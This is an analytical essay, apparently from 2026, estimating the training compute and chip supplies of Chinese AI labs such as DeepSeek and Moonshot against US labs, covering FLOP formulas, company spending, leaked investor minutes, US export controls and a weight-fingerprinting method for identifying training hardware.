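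DeepSeek was much less open about V4 than about V3. It gave the parameter and token counts for both V4 models, along with the optimizer, the batch sizes, and text lengths that rose in stages from 4,000 tokens to a million. V3's abstract included the chip-hours, but *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't give them in its abstract, its introduction or its account of the pre-training set-up. Without them, there is nothing to check the compute estimate based on token counts against, and the 8.2 million chip-hours in the table are a guess at what V4-Pro would have needed on V3's hardware. V3's cluster would have taken about five and a half months to do that much work, so DeepSeek probably used more chips, better ones, or both.

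The guess is more likely to be too low than too high. V3's training never had to go back to an earlier saved state after something went wrong, but V4's did, because the model's error sometimes jumped suddenly. Repeated steps use chip time without adding to the token count. DeepSeek dealt with the jumps by choosing each token's experts slightly ahead of time. This slowed training by about 20% while it was switched on, but DeepSeek used it only after a jump, so it added little to the total training time. A new way of connecting the model's layers also made each training step take 6.7% longer.

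When Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026, it gave the total of 2.8 trillion parameters but not the number of active ones, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* pointed out. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gave that number, 104 billion, eleven days later. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained K3 on, according to Cunningham, who instead used LongCat's figure of 35 trillion tokens. LongCat, a model from another Chinese company, Meituan, has about half as many active parameters as K3.

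With that assumption, the bare formula gives $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, while Cunningham's published estimate is $2.4 \times 10^{25}$. The article doesn't explain the extra 10%. Either an allowance for attention or a token count of about 38 trillion would account for it.

The assumed token count affects the estimate far more than the 10% does. If Moonshot had used only as many tokens for K3 as for K2, the run would have taken $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the same as V4-Pro. At 50 trillion tokens it would have taken $3.1 \times 10^{25}$. About 35 trillion tokens is a sensible guess, because DeepSeek and Meituan both used about that many in 2026, but K3's pre-training could have taken anywhere from about $1$ to $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

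Using total parameters would cause a much larger error. K3's 2.8 trillion would give $5.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 27 times too many. That is far above $10^{26}$, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required companies to report a training run, while the correct figure is about a fifth of that level. For V3, comparing the result with the chip estimate would reveal the mistake. Using all 671 billion parameters gives a token estimate of $6.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, six times what the 2,048 chips could have done at full 16-bit speed in the reported hours. This check isn't possible when a lab has published no hours, as with K3.

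Moonshot also says that K3 improves on K2's "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times, which means a better model for the same amount of compute. In the notation $E = A \times C$, this gain belongs to $A$. The token estimate measures only $C$, so dividing or multiplying K3's FLOP by 2.5 would not give the compute behind the run.

### Reinforcement learning

The token estimate covers only pre-training. Post-training took 0.2% of the hours for V3, and the later stages added 5% for R1. Post-training's share has very likely grown since then, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have published too little to estimate by how much.

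In reinforcement learning, the model first writes an attempt, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and then learns from it, which takes another six. The total is about $8N$ operations for each token of a finished attempt. The process uses more chip-hours than this suggests, because text generation is usually limited by how fast a chip can move data through its memory, which leaves much of the chip's arithmetic speed unused. Cunningham notes that modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time on generation.

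For K3, Moonshot trained nine teacher models by reinforcement learning, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one model. It created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers in which a model can run programs) for training and evaluation, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If the model wrote and learned from 10,000 tokens in each sandbox, this would have taken about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 2% of K3's pre-training compute. At 100,000 tokens it would be 20%, and at a million, twice the pre-training compute. All three token counts are conceivable for long programming tasks, so the number of sandboxes isn't enough to determine how much compute reinforcement learning took. Any of these amounts would add to the pre-training compute, so $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is a floor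 for K3 if the guess about tokens is right.

This matters for comparing labs. On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash, its smaller V4 model, with the same architecture and size as the April preview, and attributed the gains over that preview entirely to more post-training. DeepSeek says the new Flash substantially outperforms the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks. The token estimate gives Flash a quarter of Pro's compute both before and after the update, so an analyst who relied on it would credit Flash's improvement to efficiency, when some of it came from compute that the formula doesn't count.

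DeepSeek chose the benchmarks, so the improvement may be narrower than it sounds. Even so, it is safest to call a token-based estimate for any model from 2025 or later "pre-training compute".

### Leading US models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish token counts or active parameters for their current models, so an outsider can't apply either method directly. The first reasoning models are the latest generation with a usable comparison. Epoch AI's guess for OpenAI's o1 is $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times its figure for R1. Epoch calls the o1 number speculative because it had to assume that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute.

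There are only rumours about the size of 2026 models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) collects several. The chief executive of Cursor, the programming tool company, said that Claude Opus and GPT models, which scaling01 takes to mean Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, were about as large as his company's own model of 1.5 trillion parameters. Estimates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are nearer 3 trillion. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is rumoured to have 10 trillion, and scaling01 expected GPT-6 to be about the same size.

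These are total parameter counts, and treating them as active parameters would repeat the error that inflates the K3 estimate by a factor of 27. To get active parameters, an analyst has to assume what share of the total is active, which is 3.7% in K3 and 5.5% in V3. Liang Wenfeng's figure of roughly 800 billion active parameters for the largest models needs no such assumption. The table assumes 35 trillion tokens throughout.

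| Assumption about the US model | Active parameters | FLOP | Compared with Kimi K3 | Compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion in total, K3's share active | 56 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | 0.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 trillion in total, K3's share active | 111 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 10 trillion in total, K3's share active | 371 billion | $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 3.6 times | 8 times |
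| 10 trillion in total, V3's share active | 551 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 5 times | 12 times |
| Liang's figure | 800 billion | $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ | 8 times | 17 times |

If the rumours are about right, K3's pre-training used about as much compute as the GPT models on sale when it came out, and several times less than the largest US models. DeepSeek is further behind, at perhaps an eighth to a seventeenth of the largest. Both ends of that range rest on weak evidence. The 10 trillion figure is hearsay with no published method, and Liang's figure comes from leaked minutes of his meeting with investors.

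The gap would also be wider if US labs train on more text than Chinese labs or keep a larger share of their parameters active. Neither would be surprising for companies with plenty of chips. Including reinforcement learning, which these estimates omit, would probably widen the gap too, since a lab with more compute can do more of it.

In Epoch AI's data on training runs, which go up to spring 2026, the US lead in training compute is growing, though not dramatically. Epoch AI also warns against reading too much into the largest runs, because some of them, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and probably ByteDance's Doubao Pro, produced models that were weak for their size. The country with the biggest run therefore doesn't always have the best model.

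## Estimating a lab's whole compute budget

What a lab can attempt next depends on its whole compute budget, and the final training run uses only a small part of that. Outsiders can estimate the budget from the company's spending, if it has published accounts, or from its hardware, if someone has counted its chips or leaked the number. DeepSeek has published neither accounts nor a full chip count, and people have argued about its budget since January 2025.

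### Starting from company accounts

OpenAI's figures come from documents that it showed to investors and that journalists later saw. The documents reportedly listed 2024 compute costs of $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference. They also reportedly included $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost that the company spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute and estimated $5 billion in total for research and development (R&D). If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion, and the share spent on final runs would drop from 9.6% to about 8%.

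Most of the final-run spending probably went to one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, out of roughly $500 million for all final runs that year.

MiniMax and Z.ai reported their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong, so Denain and Wu only had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They converted each model's FLOP into dollars:

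$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{s \times u \times 3600} \times p$$

where $p$ is the price of a chip-hour and the other symbols are those of the chip estimate. They let $u$ vary from 15% to 35% for pre-training and $p$ from $1.50 to $3. For DeepSeek-V3, those ranges would put the final run anywhere between $4 million and $19 million, which shows how much uncertainty remains even when the FLOP count is good. They also compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, because a lab pays for a model some months before it comes out.

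The results have two biases in opposite directions. Z.ai's figure covers the fees it paid to cloud companies but leaves out its own hardware, so its true R&D total is higher and the final runs' share is lower than 12.3%. But chips sit idle more during experiments, between jobs and after crashes than during final runs, so final runs make up a larger share of a lab's computation than of its spending.

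Three companies are too few to show whether labs that follow others use a larger share of their R&D compute for final runs. They might, because they can learn from the leaders what works and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax's share of 22.6% is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. For a lab without published accounts, it is reasonable to assume that final runs take 10% to 23% of R&D compute.

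The chips that serve users are an additional part of the compute budget. Epoch AI has also broken down the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, and the table lists those figures beside OpenAI's.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Compute for users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
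| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic's figures come from press reports and a year-end projection, while the Chinese companies' come from their listing documents. Even the Chinese figures aren't fully consistent. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's spending at $141 million over twelve months, which can't be right if it spent $142 million in nine of them, but the error is too small to matter here.

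If MiniMax and Z.ai kept spending at the same rate throughout 2025, together they spent about $620 million on compute. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, about 11 times as much, which is in line with Epoch AI's finding that it spent over ten times as much as the two combined. It spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai and 28 times as much as MiniMax. The gaps in R&D compute are smaller, about 11 times for Z.ai and 22 times for MiniMax, because the small labs had few users to serve. R&D compute is the better guide to research capacity.

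### The $5.6 million headline and the A100s

DeepSeek published V3's cost in December 2024, but most people heard the number a month later, when R1 came out and technology stocks fell. They compared it with the billions that American companies spend, which meant comparing one training run with a whole company's budget. GPT-4.5's estimated cost of $400 million is a closer match. V3 cost about 1/70 of that, and about 1/900 of OpenAI's total R&D spending.

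Critics pointed out that High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, already had the cluster of 10,000 A100s that RAND cited. DeepSeek later wrote, in the material accompanying its *Nature* article on R1, that it had used A100s to prepare experiments with a smaller model.

The A100, an older chip, does 16-bit arithmetic at just under a third of the H100's speed, so the whole cluster equals about 3,200 H100s. Adding the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 brings DeepSeek's total to at least 5,200 H100-equivalents.

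DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. If final runs were 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's R&D compute, as at the other three companies, its R&D total for 2024 was 12 to 29 million chip-hours. At V3's rate of $2 an hour, that is $25 million to $58 million, enough to keep 1,400 to 3,300 H800s busy all year. DeepSeek released other models in 2024, so the true figure should be somewhat higher.

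Serving users took a similar number of chips. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek calculated that an average day of R1 use in February 2025 was worth $562,027 at a profit margin of 545%. That implies a daily cost of about $87,000, enough to rent about 1,800 chips at $2 an hour each. Adding R&D brings the total to between 3,200 and 5,100 chips, which DeepSeek could have covered with the hardware it is known to have had. It therefore didn't need a large hidden stock of chips for V3 and R1, though it may have had one.

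### SemiAnalysis's 50,000 chips

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had access to a much larger stock, about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. It also estimated that they had spent well over $1 billion on servers.

The figure covers a fleet of machines that lasts for years and does many jobs, so it doesn't contradict the $5.6 million. A billion dollars of servers that last four years costs $250 million a year, and V3's final run would be about 2% of that. Calling the $5.6 million a lie because DeepSeek owned a billion dollars of hardware repeats the mistake of comparing it with OpenAI's whole budget.

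Dario Amodei of Anthropic repeated the 50,000 figure that month but said he couldn't be sure of it. He guessed that it put DeepSeek within a factor of two or three of the major US companies. Nvidia responded to the uproar by saying that DeepSeek's compute fully complied with export rules. That doesn't refute SemiAnalysis, because Nvidia had sold the H800 legally until October 2023 and was still selling the H20.

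Amodei's comparison looks weak now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024, eight times 50,000. According to SemiAnalysis, only about 10,000 of the 50,000 chips were H100s. Another 10,000 or so were H800s, and the rest were mostly H20s, which RAND says have 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. On these figures, the fleet was equivalent to roughly 24,500 H100s, about a sixteenth of OpenAI's total.

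Many people repeated the estimate as "50,000 H100s", about twice the converted figure. The H20's fast memory makes it better at serving users than its arithmetic speed suggests, so for that purpose the fleet was equivalent to more than 24,500 H100s.

Even the smaller number is hard to reconcile with what DeepSeek produced. On a fleet of 24,500 H100-equivalents, V3's final run would have used a little over 1% of a year's chip time, while final runs at other labs took 10% to 23% of R&D compute. Serving users would have taken another 7%. DeepSeek might have run many more experiments than anyone else, High-Flyer might have used much of the fleet for trading, or many of the H20s might have been on order and not yet installed. SemiAnalysis had no obvious stake in a high number beyond the attention a surprising estimate brings to a firm that sells research, but it relied on sources that outsiders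 can't check. Its figure is best treated as an upper limit on what DeepSeek itself could use in early 2025.

### The investor minutes

The next evidence appears to come from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In late July 2026, a PDF presented as a record of his meeting with investors spread through Chinese chat groups, and the technology site Huxiu posted the text as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026). Someone had transcribed a recording with speech-recognition software and had an AI tidy the result, without marking who was speaking. The file dated the meeting to May 20. Huxiu hadn't heard the recording, and its editors warned that names and numbers might be wrong.

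The minutes contain some clear errors. In them, Liang discusses the price of "V3.2 Flash", probably a garbled reference to V4-Flash, and says that he founded DeepSeek two years earlier, when it was actually three. 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, published a version in which the sums in yuan are ten times too high, which would turn the 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) that DeepSeek raised into 500 billion. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million, so this mistake is easy to make in translation. An analyst who takes a budget from the minutes should check it against the reported size of the funding round.

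*DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had not confirmed the document by July 26. The best evidence that it is genuine comes from two reporters at a Chinese business daily, 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*. They obtained a transcript, and an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were genuine. DeepSeek didn't answer their questions.

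Two other reports are consistent with the leaked file. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026), published on May 22, two days after the date on the file and two months before the leak, described Liang giving investors the same message about putting research before revenue. People who spoke to Fan and Li said the July funding pause stemmed partly from Liang's frustration with online reports of his remarks. Neither report confirms the figures on compute. The many published versions of the remarks don't independently confirm them either, since most probably come from the same file.

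Most of the 20,000 H-series equivalents that Zhang reported from the minutes had arrived in the two months before the meeting, so DeepSeek would have had fewer than 10,000 until about March 2026.

Liang had reasons to give a low number. He was raising money, partly for compute, and having few chips made the company look both more efficient and more in need of funds. He also had little reason to advertise chips that US rules forbid. But his listeners were about to put billions into the company and could have asked to see the data centres, which limits how far he could understate the number.

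The V4 models provide a check on the figure of fewer than 10,000 chips. At the rate V3 achieved, pre-training V4-Pro and V4-Flash took about 10.3 million chip-hours. If that was 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's R&D compute for the year, the company needed between 5,200 and 12,200 chips running all year, which is consistent with the figure. With 10,000 chips, pre-training V4-Pro would have taken about five weeks, so the released models don't contradict the minutes.

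The minutes are harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate. If DeepSeek could use 20,000 H800s and H100s in January 2025, it can't have had fewer than 10,000 H-series equivalents a year later unless it gave up more than half of them. High-Flyer may have kept much of the fleet for itself, or SemiAnalysis may have overcounted. Liang may also have left out chips he didn't want to mention. The arithmetic on V3 and V4 supports the lower count, but only if DeepSeek experimented about as much as other labs.

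### One-twentieth of what?

The other compute figure in the minutes, that DeepSeek gets comparable results with about a twentieth of the leading US companies' compute, doesn't follow from the chip count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the stocks of five US labs in December 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Multiple of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 87 |
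| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 79 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 60 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 50 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 31 |

By May 2026 the multiples were probably larger, because OpenAI's computing power had been quadrupling every year and Anthropic was growing fast too. Twenty times 20,000 is 400,000, roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

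The one-twentieth figure fits training runs and R&D spending better than it fits total chips. V4-Pro's pre-training used about a seventeenth of the compute needed for a model of the size Liang attributed to the US leaders. At $2 per chip-hour, the V4 estimate of 5,200 to 12,200 chips comes to between $90 million and $215 million a year. That is between a forty-fifth and a nineteenth of Anthropic's $4.1 billion in R&D spending, so one-twentieth is near the top of the range. For total chips in 2026, one-twentieth is too high by a factor of about two to four, because the leaders use so many chips to serve customers.

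### What an 800-billion-parameter model would need

The token estimate offers a check on Liang's claim that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters, even with all the money it had raised. With 35 trillion training tokens, and DeepSeek's 20,000 chips running at 16-bit precision and 30% utilisation, the time needed is

$$t = \frac{6 \times (8 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.5 \times 10^{13})}{20{,}000 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.3} \approx \frac{1.7 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}}{5.9 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP per second}} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

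That is nearly eleven months with every chip on the one job.

Training at 8-bit precision would in theory double the speed and cut the run to five and a half months. Denain and Wu use a smaller speedup of about 1.5 times, which makes it seven months. But V3's utilisation, about a third of the 16-bit speed, already included the benefit of 8-bit numbers, so the run would still take eleven months if DeepSeek did no better on a larger model.

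The run looks affordable. It takes 157 million chip-hours, which would cost about $315 million at $2 an hour, or 4% of the $7.4 billion in new funding. Liang's statement makes more sense as a remark about the lab's computing needs beyond the run. If the final run were 10% to 23% of R&D compute, the R&D would cost $1.4 billion to $3.3 billion, and serving users might cost as much again. One year at that scale could use up most of the new funding. A questioner at the same meeting said models of this size are hard to serve because they cost so much to run, according to the translation in The Low Down.

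Liang's own estimate of the hardware was 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, for training alone and before any research, as 李 and 温 reported. A GB300 has roughly two and a half times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so 50,000 of them would finish the same run in less than two months. That is a normal length for a run at a lab that wants to stay competitive. The 20,000 chips that DeepSeek had would have done the job eventually, but the model would have been a year behind by the time it was ready. (How a lab under export controls gets chips at all, including smuggled and rented ones, is a separate matter.)

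### Experiments and users on the same chips

An eleven-month final training run would leave DeepSeek one month a year for everything else. No lab works that way, because it also needs the same machines to run experiments and serve users.

Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, described this competition at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. He said that US compute may be 10 to 100 times China's, and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into next-generation research. At his company, "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). His range is wide enough to include every multiple in the table of US labs.

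As head of a research team, Lin had an interest in saying that research is short of chips. But he was admitting his employer's weakness in front of its competitors, and the remark fits Alibaba's business, since the company sells cloud services and has many customers waiting for models. He also said that in 2023 Qwen's researchers didn't have enough compute to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so they tested ideas on one with 1.8 billion.

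Lin's complaint doesn't apply to every compute-constrained lab. Z.ai's accounts show that it spent only 5% of its compute money on serving users in the first half of 2025. The share depends on what a company sells, and it can change quickly. OpenAI spent about a quarter of its compute money on serving users in 2024 and about half in 2025. Its spending on R&D compute still grew, because its total compute spending rose from roughly $7 billion to a reported $16 billion. A lab that can't buy more chips can serve new users only by taking chips from its researchers.

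In its February 2025 account of R1's costs, DeepSeek explained that it served users on more chips by day and returned some of them to research and training at night. This uses chips that would otherwise sit idle, but the company still has to keep enough chips ready for the daytime peak.

Suppose a lab has 20,000 H100-equivalents for a year, makes one final pre-training run on 35 trillion tokens, and gets the same $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP from each chip-hour as V3 and Llama did. The table shows the effect on how many active parameters the model could have.

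| Share of chips serving users | Final run takes 9.6% of R&D compute | Final run takes 22.6% of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (as at Z.ai in early 2025) | 91 billion | 215 billion |
| 50% (as at OpenAI in 2025) | 48 billion | 113 billion |
| 80% (one reading of Lin's "vast majority") | 19 billion | 45 billion |

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and Kimi K3 has 104 billion, so the middle row is close to what Chinese labs were building in 2026. None of the combinations gets near 800 billion. With the same chips, a lab's model is nearly five times smaller in the bottom row than in the top row. Losing four-fifths of its chips would shrink the model by about as much. A chip that is only good for serving users could therefore also help a lab like Alibaba's with training, by freeing a better chip for that work.

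## Counting the chips a lab can reach under export controls

A lab under US export controls can buy AI chips that the rules allow, rent chips in foreign data centres, use smuggled chips, or use chips made in China. A total in H100-equivalents doesn't show this mix, which matters because some of these chips work well for serving models to users but poorly for training them.

### The rules since 2022

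The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. In October 2022 it began to require a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded with the H800, which stayed within the limits. In October 2023 BIS redrew the limits, which ended H800 sales. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS also began to require a licence for controlled chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was. Nvidia then sold China the much weaker H20.

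Policy on the chips just below the top has changed several times since. In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement that froze H20 orders, and in July Nvidia announced it would get licences to resume sales (Blablová and Rahman, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, 2025). In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Chinese companies buy the more powerful H200. The following month BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. H200 shipments were still on hold in February because of conditions on the approvals, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

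Sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, still need a licence that no Chinese lab is known to have. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that the requirement covers Chinese-owned companies in any country.

Until November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centres from renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia,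 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has a US parent.

The rule took effect on publication, November 19, 2026, according to its text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It gives 90 days to data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies and want to continue. They must get a licence by February 17, 2027 or "face future export restrictions". News reports describe the 90 days differently. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) put the start of the rule 90 days away, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, applied the 90 days to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

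The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a B300, the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems, scores about 40,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 300 B300s. At the rate DeepSeek achieved for V3, 760 H100s would take 15 months to pre-train V4-Pro and nearly three years to pre-train Kimi K3. A Chinese lab can still rent enough chips for many experiments without anyone needing a licence, but not enough for a competitive final run.

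### How many chips each source supplies

Legal purchases were the largest source of chips in 2024. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about one million Nvidia chips were delivered to China that year, mostly H800s and H20s. Since H800 sales had already ended, most were probably H20s, and a million H20s have the arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100s. The figure for 2026 depends mainly on the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100. Deliveries of 150,000 H200s would match the arithmetic speed of the whole legal supply of 2024, but H200s would add nothing if shipments stayed on hold.

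The best number for rented chips comes from a single project. About 36,000 Blackwells, equivalent to between 80,000 and 90,000 H100s, were being installed in Malaysia for use by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. This is a minimum for all Chinese companies combined and doesn't show how much a smaller lab rents. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a data centre company. US policymakers are examining the deals because some of the chips may have gone to China. At the Malaysian project's cost of about $70,000 per chip, $12 billion would buy about 170,000 Blackwells, but it is unclear how many of them Chinese companies used.

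The Malaysian project is more than a hundred times over the new threshold, so the operator will probably need a licence to serve ByteDance. The rule's exemption for commercial recommendation systems might cover part of the work.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to count because nobody involved reports them. Blablová and Rahman think that tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips probably reached China this way in 2024. That is far fewer than the million delivered legally, but smuggled chips are usually more powerful. If 30,000 H100s arrived, they added a fifth as much arithmetic capacity as all the legal chips.

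Chinese-made chips are now the largest source on paper. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. These estimates could be well off. In mid-2025 the reported target for that year was 400,000, half of Epoch AI's later figure. The 2026 total consists of three models:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Speed compared with an H100 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
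|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | about half | slower, more widely available | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | about three quarters | mostly stockpiled foreign memory | about 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | about half | fast, mostly Chinese-made | about 160,000 |

The rows add up to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. Half of the chips are 950PRs, which are a poor fit for training because Huawei designed them for the part of serving in which the model reads a user's prompt. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts for the 910C in 2026, so that part of the supply won't repeat.

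Other Chinese companies add smaller amounts. Cunningham gives an estimate of 142,000 chips for Cambricon in 2025 and reports of about 52,000 for Iluvatar CoreX by mid-2025. Engineers can't easily combine chips from different makers in one training cluster, because the chips use different software and connections.

The best figures for each source cover different years, so they can't be added together:

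| Source | Best quantity | H100-equivalents | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchase | about 1 million Nvidia chips in 2024 | about 150,000 if all were H20s | number of H200s delivered in 2026 |
| Rental abroad | 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance | 80,000 to 90,000 | other customers and sites |
| Smuggling | tens of thousands of Nvidia chips in 2024 | tens of thousands | no direct count |
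| Chinese-made | 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 | 880,000 | Huawei's memory supply and how well the chips work |

### The allegations against DeepSeek and Moonshot

National totals don't show how many chips one lab has. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips to develop its next model. The report relied on unnamed sources, as Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) noted.

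In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official, also unnamed, said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official said the US expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before the release, but wouldn't say how the US government knew about the training or how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, according to a Reuters story carried by Arab News.

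In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, took the post to mean that Moonshot had both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds.

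If that reading is right, buying the servers without a licence would have broken the rules, but the alleged renting in Thailand would probably have been legal in July, because the rule on remote access came four months later. BIS now takes a stricter view of some earlier arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about them "contestable".

Neither the officials nor the reporters published technical evidence. Will DePue of Unemployment Labs did in November 2026, using only the models' published parameters. Training starts from random numbers that depend on the starting seed and on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished model. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced the traces. In a search of that size, the strongest chance match would be about 8 standard deviations from random,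 while the best evidence for each model ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. The method also identified the correct chip family for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

The two DeepSeek-V4 models and Kimi K3 match Blackwell chips, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 match the older Hopper family. MiniMax and Ant Group have also moved to Blackwell. The newest models that DePue could analyze from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match Hopper. However, the method can't distinguish an H800 that a lab bought legally in 2023 from a banned H100.

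The match identifies the chip that generated a model's starting weights, so a lab could in principle have generated them on a Blackwell chip and trained the model on other chips. That would be odd, so training on Blackwell chips is the more natural reading. The test can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law.

DePue estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months and V4-Flash on 1,000 to 1,500 for six to eight weeks. If DeepSeek trained them at the same time, it needed 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells, which also fits the "several thousand" in the earlier reports. That is equivalent to 7,000 to 10,000 H100s, about as many as the leaked investor minutes imply DeepSeek had at the time. The agreement is only rough, since DePue's range for V4-Pro alone is 750 to 6,000 Blackwells.

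Huawei's part in V4 is less clear. DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek did some of the training on Ascends, but Huawei didn't specify a stage in its own statement. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no mention of Ascend training in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports. According to the leaked minutes, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that this number of chips could serve DeepSeek's current users and handle much of its post-training. DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 on Blackwells and used Ascends for some of the later work.

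### What an Ascend chip is worth

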